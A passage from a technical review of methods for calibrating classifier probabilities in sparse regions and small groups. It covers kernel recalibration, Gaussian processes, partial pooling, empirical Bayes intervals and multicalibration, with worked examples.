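| K-Cal, LoCal Nets loss | 0.0086 | 0.819 | 0.0043 | 0.758 | 0.0177 | 0.691 |
| K-Cal, original | 0.0095 | 0.792 | 0.0043 | 0.759 | 0.0165 | 0.718 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.0099 | 0.813 | 0.0027 | 0.812 | 0.0276 | 0.964 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0180 | 0.854 | 0.0053 | 0.703 | 0.0418 | 0.952 |
| No correction | 0.0154 | 0.874 | 0.0032 | 0.825 | 0.0768 | 0.970 |

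LoCal Nets had the lowest average error on all three collections. Their lead on CIFAR-10 is small (0.0079 against 0.0086), but it is probably real, because results varied by only about 0.0003 between seeds. The test favours LoCal Nets somewhat, because the metric uses the same kernel width used to train them.

On log loss, which doesn't depend on a kernel, LoCal Nets were best on CIFAR-100 (1.125, against 1.154 for Dirichlet calibration) and TissueMNIST, but fourth on CIFAR-10, behind Dirichlet calibration and both versions of K-Cal. Some of the gain comes from more accurate predicted labels rather than better calibration, since accuracy on TissueMNIST rose from 60.3% to 63.0%. Dirichlet calibration had a lower ECE than LoCal Nets on CIFAR-10 and TissueMNIST.

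The maximum errors are much less convincing. On CIFAR-100, LoCal Nets and Platt scaling differ by 0.001, while Platt scaling's result varied by 0.041 between seeds. On TissueMNIST, LoCal Nets did 0.038 worse than the K-Cal version with the same loss, but that difference is about as large as the variation between seeds. LoCal Nets have a clear lead only on CIFAR-10.

### Are the large maxima real?

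A perfectly calibrated model could easily get a maximum of 0.7, which, taken literally, means that predictions around some input are off by 70 percentage points. This can happen because the published formula counts each input among its own neighbours, so it compares an isolated input's prediction mostly with that input's own outcome.

Suppose 20 test images are so isolated that nearly all the kernel's weight falls on the image itself. The model gives each a 10% probability of being a cat, which is exactly right. The chance that at least one is a cat is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If one is, the gap for that image is 0.9, so the maximum gap over the test set is at least 0.9.

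Barbera and colleagues leave out confidence bins with fewer than 20 cases. This removes only some of the noise, because most of the weight in a bin of 500 cases can still fall on one of them. They don't report effective sample sizes for the inputs with the largest errors, or the maximum error a calibrated model would get on the same images. Either would help separate noise from miscalibration.

The lower maximum on CIFAR-10 isn't conclusive either. LoCal Nets pull inputs closer together, so if the metric measures distance in the new representation, fewer inputs are isolated. The maximum could then fall without any probability becoming more accurate.

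The averages are better evidence because a few isolated inputs hardly affect them. On TissueMNIST, the uncorrected model was clearly miscalibrated, with an average local error of 0.077 and an ECE of 0.073. LoCal Nets removed most of that error, but it is unknown whether they also corrected the predictions on the rarest inputs.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process uses a similar kernel but, unlike a weighted average, takes account of how far away the evidence is. It treats the log-odds of the event as an unknown function of the input. Before seeing any data, it assigns the function a prior at every input, with a mean (often 0, which means a probability of 50%) and a variance. The kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

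$$k(r)=e^{-r^2/2},$$

where $r$ is the distance between the inputs in length-scales, a unit that the developer chooses or estimates from the data.

Suppose we could observe the function without noise at one input, and its value there were 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. At a distance $r$ from that input, the expected value would be $2k(r)$, and a fraction $1-k(r)^2$ of the prior variance would remain.

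| Distance in length-scales | Correlation | Prior variance removed | Expected log-odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 78% | 1.76 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 37% | 1.21 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.8% | 0.27 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.02 | 51% |

At two length-scales, the observation removes only $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, of the prior variance, so the forecast is close to the prior. A thousand more observations at the same spot would remove nothing further, because they would repeat a value we already know. Real outcomes are yes or no rather than exact log-odds, so each one removes even less.

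### Distance-aware networks

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, not from the training data. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) replace the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose predictions return towards the prior as an input moves away from the training cases in the network's internal representation.

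That isn't enough if the network maps an unfamiliar input onto the same features as familiar ones, a failure known as feature collapse. In their two-dimensional example, a network with only the new last layer was still highly confident in places far from the training data. They therefore add spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can change the distances between inputs. It suits networks whose layers each add a change to their input. If the changes to two inputs differ by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between them, then after $m$ layers that distance has been multiplied by a factor between

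$$(1-\alpha)^m \quad\text{and}\quad (1+\alpha)^m.$$

With 10 layers and $\alpha=0.1$, the factor is between 0.35 and 2.6, so distant inputs stay fairly distant. With $\alpha=0.5$, it is between 0.001 and 58, which puts almost no constraint on distances. A small $\alpha$ preserves distances better but limits what the network can learn. Liu and colleagues recommend a looser limit, and note that a network that compresses its input cannot preserve distances exactly.

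The combination, called SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), was better calibrated than other single-network methods on image and language benchmarks, and better at detecting inputs from outside the training distribution.

### Wider uncertainty is not calibration

A model that reverts to 50% when it has no data is cautious, but 50% may be far from the true frequency. Suppose 2% of people in a screening programme have skin cancer, and the rate is the same among patients with unusual photographs. A model that gives those patients a 50% risk overestimates their risk by 48 percentage points.

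Liu and colleagues justify equal probabilities as protection against the worst case. A forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens. A forecast of 2% has an error of almost 0 for a healthy patient but 0.96 for one with cancer, so it would do much worse than the 50% forecast if an adversary chose the outcomes. If the true rate is 2%, though, the 2% forecast has an average error of only 0.02. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the equal split is conservative and assumes an adversarial world.

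The variance describes the model's uncertainty about the probability, which can be low even when the probability is 50%. Its accuracy depends on the kernel. If the developer assumes a length-scale twice as long as the right one, an input two length-scales from the data appears to be only one away, and the model removes 37% of the prior variance instead of 1.8%. Its intervals will then be too narrow where data are scarce.

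*ContraMap* (2026), which describes a method for mapping a robot's surroundings, makes the same distinction for its distance-aware score. The score ranks places by uncertainty, but it isn't a calibrated probability. A ranking is enough to decide which cases to refer to a doctor, but converting it into a risk, such as 2% or 20%, requires outcomes from the region or an assumption about them.

### When neighbours have different probabilities

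All these methods assume that inputs close together in the representation have similar outcome probabilities. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting bias by $L\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the radius of the neighbourhood and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the probability changes inside it. If the probability can change by 10 points per unit of distance, the bias is at most 5 points for a radius of 0.5 and at most 30 points for a radius of 3. The bound is looser in sparse regions because they need larger neighbourhoods.

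The assumption can fail because the probability changes abruptly, as with a single harmful mutation. It can also fail because training, which rewards only features that separate the classes, has removed the differences between inputs from their features. In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, all inputs from one class have nearly the same features. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the result as a code with essentially one word per class, and *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects it to feature collapse. If rare and common members of a class share the same features, a kernel average gives them the same correction, as temperature scaling would.

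Features can also keep the information that determines the label but lose the information that determines how reliable the label is. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) finds this problem in models that predict a number together with its variance, because features learned to predict the number may not contain what is needed to predict the variance. The paper describes the compression of distances as less harmful in binary classification, so the finding applies only partly there.

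In a simulation with 100 input variables, Wang and colleagues found that the centres of the two classes were about 2.5 units apart in the raw data, for both training and calibration cases. In the features learned from the training data, the centres were 3.7 units apart for training cases but only 3.0 for calibration cases. Neighbours taken from the training data would therefore make the classes look better separated than they are for new inputs, which is a good reason to take neighbours from the calibration cases instead.

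Near the boundary between the classes, the outcomes of neighbouring calibration cases still gave better estimates of the true probability than the network did. But Wang and colleagues' correction was less accurate where the true probability varied a lot within a neighbourhood, and they advise relying more on the shared correction there.

A test on real photographs was less encouraging. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared ways to detect its 708 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Each method's score was the chance that it rated a random mistake as more suspicious than a random correct prediction. Plain confidence scored 0.923, while distance from the centre of the predicted class, measured in the network's features, scored 0.822. Adding distance to a combination of two confidence measures lowered the score from 0.924 to 0.881.

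Distance did contain some information about errors, since 0.5 would be chance, but it added nothing useful to confidence. The result comes from one training run on one balanced data set, with a crude distance measure. Gogulapati also didn't look at the outcomes of neighbouring cases, which kernel recalibration uses. The result is therefore stronger evidence against treating distance itself as a sign of error than against borrowing from neighbours.

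Borrowing from similar inputs assumes that a model makes similar errors on them. To test this, a developer can pair calibration cases with close neighbours, using each case only once, and average the product of the two errors across pairs. The same product measures a model's squared error when an input appears twice. If neighbours tend to share the same error, the average is positive. If the average is near zero, the neighbours have no shared error to correct.

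Suppose the model gives 90% confidence in a region where it is right 70% of the time. The expected product of two neighbours' errors is $0.2^2=0.04$, but 20 cases give only 10 pairs, and the standard error is about 0.08. One rare region therefore has too few cases to confirm that neighbours share errors. Pooling a hundred such regions gives 1,000 pairs and a standard error of about 0.008, which is small enough to test whether the assumption generally holds in rare regions. This works even if the model is overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others.

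## Pooling estimates across groups

Other groups can provide evidence about a group with few labelled cases, even if their inputs are very different. They show how far a group's accuracy usually is from the model's forecast, and so whether a large gap measured on 20 cases is more likely to be real or due to chance.

A developer who wants to correct a model's forecasts in many groups has three choices. The first is a separate correction for each group. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), a study of a hiring platform, fits Platt scaling separately to three firms' data on which new employees stayed for 90 days. The gaps between predicted and observed retention shrank but were still 5.4, 5.9 and 3.8 percentage points. The second choice is one correction for all groups, which is precise but can't remove errors that differ between them. The third is partial pooling, which pulls each group's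 estimate towards the overall one, more strongly when the group has fewer cases.

### The beta-binomial estimate

Take the region where a model gives its labels a confidence of 0.90 and 14 of 20 are right. Let $q$ be the true share of correct labels there. Partial pooling treats the values of $q$ in different regions as draws from a common distribution, called the prior. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

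$$q^{a-1}(1-q)^{b-1}.$$

Its mean is $m = a/(a+b)$, and $s = a+b$ is its strength. A larger $s$ means the regions differ less.

If $k$ of $n$ labels are right, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by $q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$. The product is another beta distribution, with $a+k$ in place of $a$ and $b+n-k$ in place of $b$. Its mean is the beta-binomial estimate:

$$\hat q = \frac{a+k}{a+b+n} = \frac{s}{s+n}\,m + \frac{n}{s+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

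The prior therefore counts as $s$ extra cases, of which a share $m$ are right. With a mean of 0.90 and a strength of 40, it adds 36 right labels and 4 wrong ones, so the estimate for the region is

$$\hat q = \frac{36+14}{40+20} = \frac{50}{60} \approx 0.83.$$

The region's own data get a third of the weight. If the region had 200 cases and 140 were right, its data would get five sixths of the weight, and the estimate would be 0.73. A strength of zero gives each group a separate estimate, and an infinite strength gives every group the same one.

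The prior's mean matters as well as its strength. Lavi and colleagues include a version of histogram binning with $a=b=1$, which adds one right and one wrong case to every bin. For 14 right out of 20, this gives 15/22, or 0.68. The estimate moves away from 0.90 because this prior has a mean of 0.5 and is not based on the other groups.

### Estimating the strength from the data

The developer can estimate the strength from how much the groups differ. Under a beta distribution, the variance of the true rates is

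$$\tau^2 = \frac{m(1-m)}{s+1}.$$

With $m = 0.9$ and $s = 40$, the true rates have a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. Observed frequencies vary more than this because they include sampling noise. If every group has $n$ cases, their variance is

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\tau^2.$$

For groups of 20, the observed frequencies have a standard deviation of 8.1 points, while noise alone would produce 6.7. The developer subtracts the noise variance from the observed variance to get $\tau^2$, then converts it into a strength.

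This works badly with few groups because it relies on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. With 10 groups of 20 cases, the standard error of the observed variance is more than half the variance itself. If the observed variance is one standard error too high, the estimated strength is about 14 instead of 40. In roughly a third of samples, the observed variance would be smaller than the noise variance, so the groups would appear not to differ at all and the estimated strength would be infinite. The estimate for the region with 14 right out of 20 could be anything from 0.78 to 0.90. With 1,000 groups, if the variance is off by one standard error, the strength is between about 34 and 49, and the estimate for that region is 0.83 or 0.84.

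Hoff (2022) warns in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* that analysts too often ignore the uncertainty in the estimated spread. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data, and many treat the estimated spread as known. Remedies include widening the intervals and repeating the whole calculation on resampled data. A developer with 10 groups should at least check how much the answer changes under other plausible pooling strengths.

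### When pooling helps and when it harms

Pooling reduces random error but introduces bias. The table compares the typical (root-mean-square) error of the three choices for a region with 20 cases and a prior with mean 0.90 and strength 40.

| True rate in the region | Separate estimate | 0.90 for every region | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 0.85 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
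| 0.80 | 0.089 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.200 | 0.138 |

If the true rate is 0.85, partial pooling cuts the error from 0.080 to 0.043. If the true rate is 0.70, it raises the error from 0.10 to 0.14, because the pooled estimate is 0.13 too high on average. Partial pooling is more accurate than a separate estimate when the true rate is between about 0.77 and 0.96.

Whether partial pooling is a good choice depends on how well the prior describes the region. If true rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.90 and a strength of 40, fewer than one region in 1,000 has a true rate of 0.70 or below. Averaged over all regions, the typical error is then 6.6 points for separate estimates, 4.7 for a shared estimate and 3.8 for partial pooling.

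But if the prior comes mostly from well-supported regions, it may not describe a rare one. Models are often more overconfident in sparse regions, so 0.90 may be too high a target there. Pulling the estimate towards the average of similarly sparse regions is better. If that average were 0.85 and the prior had the same strength, the estimate for 14 out of 20 would be 0.80 instead of 0.83.

### The James-Stein result

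Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that pooling can lower the total error even when nobody knows how the true values are distributed. Suppose $K$ groups have estimates $z_1,\dots,z_K$, each with an independent error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their estimator pulls every one of them towards a fixed value $c$:

$$\hat\theta_i = c + \left(1-\frac{(K-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_j (z_j-c)^2}\right)(z_i-c).$$

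If there are at least three groups, the total expected squared error is lower than that of the separate estimates, for any true values and any $c$. Estimates far from $c$ increase the sum in the denominator, which weakens the pull toward $c$.

The guarantee covers only the total expected squared error across groups. Suppose there are 10 groups and each group's estimate has a standard error of 6.7 points. The true rate is 0.90 in nine groups and 0.70 in the tenth, three standard errors lower. With $c = 0.90$, the total expected squared error falls by 40%. The typical error falls from 6.7 to 4.0 points in each of the nine groups but rises from 6.7 to 11.3 points in the tenth.

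In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) simulated 40 hospitals with 200 patients each. They estimated how well a model ranked patients by risk in each hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pooling reduced the typical error from 0.047 to 0.028 on average, but in the hospital where the model truly ranked patients worst, the error rose slightly, from 0.055 to 0.057. The simulation measured ranking rather than calibration, but the trade-off is the same.

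### Hierarchical logistic recalibration

The beta-binomial estimate handles one confidence level at a time. Hierarchical logistic recalibration pools whole correction curves. It gives each group $g$ its own version of Platt scaling,

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = \alpha_g + \beta_g z,$$

where $z$ is the log-odds of the model's forecast and $h$ is the corrected probability. The pairs $(\alpha_g,\beta_g)$ come from a shared two-dimensional bell curve. The developer estimates the centre and spread of that curve along with the groups' intercepts and slopes, so groups with few cases end up close to the average correction.

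Suppose the average correction leaves forecasts unchanged, only the intercepts differ between groups, and their standard deviation is 0.5. Near a forecast of 0.90, groups then differ by about 4.5 points. For the region with 14 right out of 20, the most probable intercept is $-0.63$, which lowers 0.90 to 0.83, as the beta-binomial estimate did. The same intercept would lower a forecast of 0.60 in that region to 0.44, although none of the 20 cases had such a forecast. This adjustment helps if the model's error is a constant shift in log-odds, but otherwise makes forecasts worse.

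Slopes are harder to estimate than intercepts. If every case in a region has the same forecast, the region's slope can't be estimated from its own data, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the other regions. *ACCEPT 3.0*, which recalibrates a tool for predicting flare-ups of chronic lung disease, therefore uses a partly pooled intercept for each country but one slope for all of them.

van Klaveren and colleagues also show how much the choice of groups matters. They fitted a model of death after severe head injury to 1,716 patients in 19 European hospitals. The intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.82 and the slopes 0.16. When they tested the model on 3,135 patients in 36 hospitals outside Europe, the spread was almost the same (0.81 and 0.15), but the average intercept was 1.44 instead of 0.24. European data would have been a good guide to how much hospitals differ and a poor guide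 to the average a new hospital should be pulled towards.

In *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025) compared partly pooled calibration curves with curves fitted to each hospital separately. They used simulated data so that they knew the correct curves, generating a million artificial patients for each of 10 hospitals from real data about ovarian tumours and drawing small samples from them. When a logistic regression generated the outcomes, the pooled curves were best or equal best at every sample size. When a more irregular model generated them, the pooled curves were better with small samples, but the separate curves were better once each hospital had more than about 500 patients with cancer. The best method also varied between hospitals.

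Barreñada and colleagues warn against calling a model "well calibrated" based on its average curve, because a model that overestimates risk on average can still underestimate it in particular hospitals. In their simulations, the methods tended to underestimate how much hospitals differ, especially for risks far from the overall frequency of the disease.

Partial pooling can add little when a shared correction already works well. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested partly pooled offsets for each question source in a language-model forecasting system. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised accuracy by 0.72 points on a 100-point scale derived from the Brier score, and the hierarchical version with these offsets raised it by 0.98. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from recalibration.

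### Grouping rare tags by frequency

An early example of pooling for rare categories comes from software that labels each word in a sentence with one of several hundred grammatical or semantic tags. Most tags occur too rarely to have their own correction. In *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*, Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021) assumed that tags of similar frequency have similar calibration errors. They sorted the tags by frequency, divided them into five groups with roughly equal numbers of training words, and fitted a separate correction for each group. For the grammatical tagger, the most frequent group contained one tag and the rarest contained 382.

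For those 382 tags, a single histogram-binning correction shared by all tags increased the calibration error from 0.040 to 0.042, while separate corrections for the five groups reduced it to 0.022. In the semantic tagger, the error for the rarest group fell from 0.055 to 0.041 with a shared correction and to 0.015 with five separate ones. The two approaches had similar average errors over all tags, so most of the benefit would not have shown in an overall score.

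However, all tags within a group get the same correction, including the 382 in the rare group. The error measure also combines these 382 tags, so overestimates for some can cancel out underestimates for others. These tags are rare outcomes, which can also come from common inputs.

### How Clustered Calibration works

Unlike hospitals and tags, regions of a model's input space usually have no labels. Clustered Calibration, which Lavi and colleagues proposed in 2025, finds the groups itself and then partly pools their corrections.

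It begins with a representation $\phi(x)$ taken from the trained model. For a model made of decision trees, this can be a record of which branch each tree assigns the input to (coverage), or a list of how much each feature contributed to the prediction (SHAP values). For neural networks, it is the output of a late layer. The k-means algorithm then sorts the calibration cases into $K$ clusters around centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, with four clusters as the default. Each input belongs partly to every cluster, with weights

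$$w_k(x) = \frac{e^{-d^2(\phi(x),\mu_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d^2(\phi(x),\mu_j)}},$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers.

Next, the method fits one shared correction with parameters $\theta_0$, such as the two numbers in Platt scaling. For each cluster, it then finds the parameters $\theta_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_i w_k(x_i)\,\ell_i(\theta_k) + \lambda\,\|\theta_k-\theta_0\|^2,$$

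where $\ell_i$ is the log loss on case $i$. The penalty pulls each cluster's correction towards the shared one. Because the loss is a sum over cases and the penalty is not, large clusters can depart further from the shared correction than small ones. The final probability is a soft mixture of the clusters' corrections, weighted by $w_k(x)$.

The default penalty for tabular data, $\lambda = 0.05$, is weak. Suppose the 20 cases formed their own cluster, the shared correction left 0.90 unchanged, and only the intercept could vary. The default would then give a corrected confidence of 0.71, almost the raw frequency. The corrected confidence would be 0.79 with $\lambda = 1$, 0.83 with $\lambda = 2$ (matching the earlier estimate), and 0.87 with $\lambda = 5$.

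The soft weights can cause much more of the pooling. If the four centres are all at a cosine distance of 1 from one another, an input exactly on one centre gets a weight of only 48% for its own cluster and 17% for each of the others. If 20 of 10,000 calibration cases lie on a rare cluster's centre and the rest lie on other centres, the 20 contribute only 0.5% of the weight used to fit the rare cluster's correction. That correction would be nearly the same as the shared one. K-means is also unlikely to create such a small cluster when it can use only four.

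### What Clustered Calibration gained

Lavi and colleagues tested the method on six tabular datasets, using tree-based models of six sizes. They compared the best of nine clustered corrections with the best of three shared ones, which gives clustering more chances to do well by luck. The clustered version had lower log loss in all 36 comparisons. The table shows the average changes; negative numbers are improvements.

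| Data set | Cases | Change in log loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Default | 690 | −1.55% | +0.09% |
| Stroke | 5,110 | −0.76% | −0.34% |
| Diabetes 130 | 101,766 | −0.17% | −0.11% |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 45,889 | −0.16% | −0.17% |
| WiDS Datathon (hospital data) | 91,713 | −0.16% | −0.09% |
| Adult (census data) | 48,842 | −0.12% | −0.12% |

The gains from clustering are consistent but small. On average over the six data sets, shared Platt scaling reduced log loss from 0.376 to 0.300, and clustering reduced it to 0.298. The largest gain, on Credit Default, is also the least certain, because each split had only 138 cases for calibration and 138 for testing, and the Brier score got slightly worse.

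Results on images and text were mixed. Clustering improved the best shared correction by 0.6% on CIFAR-100 photographs, but by less than 0.1% on ImageNet and on BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images. On IMDB film reviews, clustering lowered the best log loss from 0.328 to 0.324, while separate corrections for each confidence level reached 0.300. The separate corrections also did better than clustering on a data set of emotional messages. Lavi and colleagues suggest that clusters of text may reflect topic more than reliability.

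In a test that isolated the value of partial pooling, removing the penalty raised log loss on the Adult and WiDS data by 1.29% on average, far more than clustering had reduced it on either data set. Even a light penalty can prevent extreme corrections. In the stroke data, for example, one cluster consisted mostly of people aged 13 to 29, almost none of whom had had a stroke. A correction fitted to that cluster alone could push their predicted risk towards zero on the basis of very few events.

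These results do not show that the method helps the smallest clusters. Lavi and colleagues report scores for whole data sets and do not compare log loss before and after correction in each cluster. In a cluster with 0.2% of cases, correcting a confidence of 0.90 to the true rate of 0.70 would lower the overall log loss by only 0.0003, a fifth of the average gain from clustering. The gains could therefore come entirely from common inputs.

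The reported local calibration error (LCE) was 0.577 for shared Platt scaling, 0.573 with coverage clusters and 0.662 with SHAP clusters. LCE is noisy, but these values show no sign of a large local benefit from clustering.

### Coverage averaged over groups

Partial pooling also produces intervals, which need careful interpretation. For the region with 14 right out of 20, the beta distribution after pooling gives a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.92, which includes the model's forecast of 0.90. The interval from the region's own data is much wider, 0.46 to 0.88, but excludes the forecast.

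The intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average across regions, provided the regions' true rates follow the prior. For a given region, the percentage depends on how unusual its true rate is. Over repeated samples of 20 cases, the interval contains the true rate almost every time if that rate is 0.90, 96% of the time if it is 0.85, and only 23% of the time if it is 0.70.

Hoff shows that coverage can fall arbitrarily close to zero for a group far enough from the rest. The groups with the worst coverage may be the ones people worry about most, such as counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) combines a randomised trial with other data, and openly allows lower coverage in some subgroups in exchange for shorter intervals. Its intervals were 15 to 50%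 shorter than those from the trial alone and contained the true value at least 95% of the time on average.

Average coverage can fail if the prior has the wrong shape. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) widen the intervals in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* so that average coverage holds however the groups' true values are distributed. Their guarantee still doesn't apply to each group separately.

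*Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an analyst tries to correct the coverage of posterior intervals near the values that the data suggest. In its simple model, a group's true value $\theta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (the prior), and a measurement $y$ adds noise of the same size. The distribution of $\theta$ given $y$ (the posterior) then has mean $y/2$ and standard deviation 0.71. Its intervals have the right coverage on average over values of $\theta$ drawn from the prior.

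The alternative is to draw values of $\theta$ from the posterior, simulate new measurements from them, and adjust the intervals until they fit those simulations. If $y$ is 1, the posterior and the simulated measurements are both centred on 0.5, and pooling pulls the estimates based on those measurements down to about 0.25. The procedure treats this gap as an error and corrects it by moving the centre of the original estimate from $y/2$ to $3y/4$, which halves the pooling. It also reduces the standard deviation to 0.61.

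| | Standard intervals | After posterior recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage over groups | 95% | 87% |
| Coverage for a group at the prior mean | 99% | 89% |
| Coverage for a group 3 standard deviations away | 41% | 72% |

These percentages follow from the two formulas. Recalibration improves coverage for the unusual group but worsens it for groups in general, and coverage reaches 95% for neither. Cai and colleagues note that practitioners often want less pooling because they care about coverage at the true value. The procedure could count as a compromise, though Cai and colleagues aren't fully convinced by that argument. They expect it to work better in models with many groups, because the groups then stand in for draws from the prior. In that case, it again calibrates the average over groups.

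Fitting a separate adjustment for each group brings back the original shortage of data. Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, calibrates the weight given to each group's data, finds that these weights are unstable in small groups, and stabilises them by shrinkage.

Hoff describes intervals that borrow strength from other groups while keeping exactly 95% coverage for every group, whatever its true value. They use the other groups only to decide where an interval should be narrow. In data on radon in 916 homes across 82 Minnesota counties, these intervals were narrower than ordinary ones in 77 counties, and the ordinary ones were 30% wider on average. The method assumes that measurements within a county follow a bell curve, so it doesn't apply directly to 20 yes-or-no outcomes.

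For a region like that, a developer can use the pooled estimate of 0.83 as the working forecast and still judge the region by its own, wider interval. The choice between the two matters most if the developer picked the region because it seemed unusual, since the average over other regions is then least likely to apply.

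## Multicalibration on small groups

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated in every group of a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. For example, a patient can be a woman, over 70 and diabetic, and a model can be miscalibrated in any of those groups. Partial pooling, by contrast, usually puts each case in one group.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. A lender could give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the forecast is calibrated for the community, but the lender still turns away members who would very likely repay. Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be calibrated for those members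 too if they form one of the groups in its collection.

Let $p^*(X)$ be the conditional probability. A model $f$ is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on a collection $\mathcal{C}$ if, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every prediction $v$,

$$\big|\,v-\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(X)\mid X\in S,\ f(X)=v\,]\,\big|\le\alpha.$$

The definition allows exceptions for up to a share $\alpha$ of each group. In the example of 1,000 patients, the model that predicts 12% for everyone is multicalibrated if the only group is the whole population. If the collection also contains the group of patients with the rare form, a multicalibrated model has to predict a risk of about 50% for them.

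Multicalibration requires that membership in a group be computable from the input, for example by checking four attributes or running a small decision tree. This excludes the groups that no simple rule can describe, which make a guarantee for every possible group hard to meet.

### Finding and correcting errors

The original algorithm can start from any model, or from a forecast of 50% for everyone.

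1. Divide the range of predictions into intervals of width $\lambda$.
2. For each group and each interval, take the members whose current predictions fall in that interval, and compare their average prediction with the observed frequency of the event.
3. If the two differ by more than about $\alpha$, shift the predictions of all those members by the difference.
4. Repeat until nothing needs correcting, then give all inputs in an interval their average prediction.

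Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of a complication for each of 1,000 patients. The collection has two groups, patients over 70 and patients with diabetes. The intervals are one percentage point wide, and the algorithm corrects any gap above two percentage points. For simplicity, the observed frequencies equal the true risks.

| Patients | Number | True risk | Start | After correcting over-70s | After correcting diabetics | After correcting over-70s again |
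|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 700 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Over 70 only | 200 | 20% | 10% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 20% |
| Diabetes only | 80 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 20 | 60% | 10% | 23.6% | 60% | 60% |

The 20 diabetics over 70 get the right forecast even though they aren't a group in the collection. The first correction gave the over-70s a different prediction from the other patients, so the algorithm then considered diabetics over 70 separately from younger diabetics.

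The process stops after a limited number of corrections, because each one lowers the model's average squared distance from the conditional probabilities by at least a fixed amount, and that distance can't fall below zero. If the group members in an interval make up a share $\beta$ of the population, correcting a gap of $\delta$ lowers the distance by $\beta\delta^2$. The first correction in the table lowers it from 0.0078 to 0.0037.

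New cases need the same corrections. As a practical solution, *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving the corrections in a list and applying them in order to each new prediction.

With real data, the repeated corrections can cause overfitting. Each correction changes which cases fall in which interval, so the next comparison depends on outcomes that the algorithm has already used. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this overfitting with a technique from differential privacy, the study of how to answer questions about a data set without revealing individual records. The algorithm submits its current average prediction and receives a new estimate only if that prediction is far enough off.

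### How overlapping groups share data

Suppose a data set has 10,000 cases and ten yes-or-no attributes, each evenly split and independent of the others. Dividing the cases by all ten attributes gives 1,024 cells with about 10 cases each. Defining groups by only one or two attributes gives 200 groups, with about 5,000 cases in each one-attribute group and 2,500 in each two-attribute group. Every case belongs to 55 of these groups, and its outcome counts as evidence in each of them. Because groups can overlap, adding more doesn't reduce the number of cases in the existing ones.

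Sharing also lets the outcomes in a large group affect the predictions for a small group inside it. In the table, the first correction used the outcomes of all 220 patients over 70, and it moved the predicted risk for the 20 patients with both characteristics from 10% to 23.6%, closer to their true risk. But if their true risk had been 5%, the frequency among the over-70s would have been 18.6%, and the correction would have increased the error for those 20 from 5 points to 13.6.

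The later correction for diabetics can repair this, but it relies on the 20 patients' own outcomes. With real outcomes, an estimate of 60% from 20 cases has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Overlap therefore helps a rare group only to the extent that its errors are similar to those of the larger groups that contain it.

### The minimum group size

The original guarantee covers only groups that hold at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. Up to constants and smaller factors, it requires

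$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

labelled cases, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups. The number of groups matters little because it appears inside a logarithm, but the minimum size matters a great deal. Lowering $\gamma$ from 10% to 0.2% multiplies the requirement by about 350.

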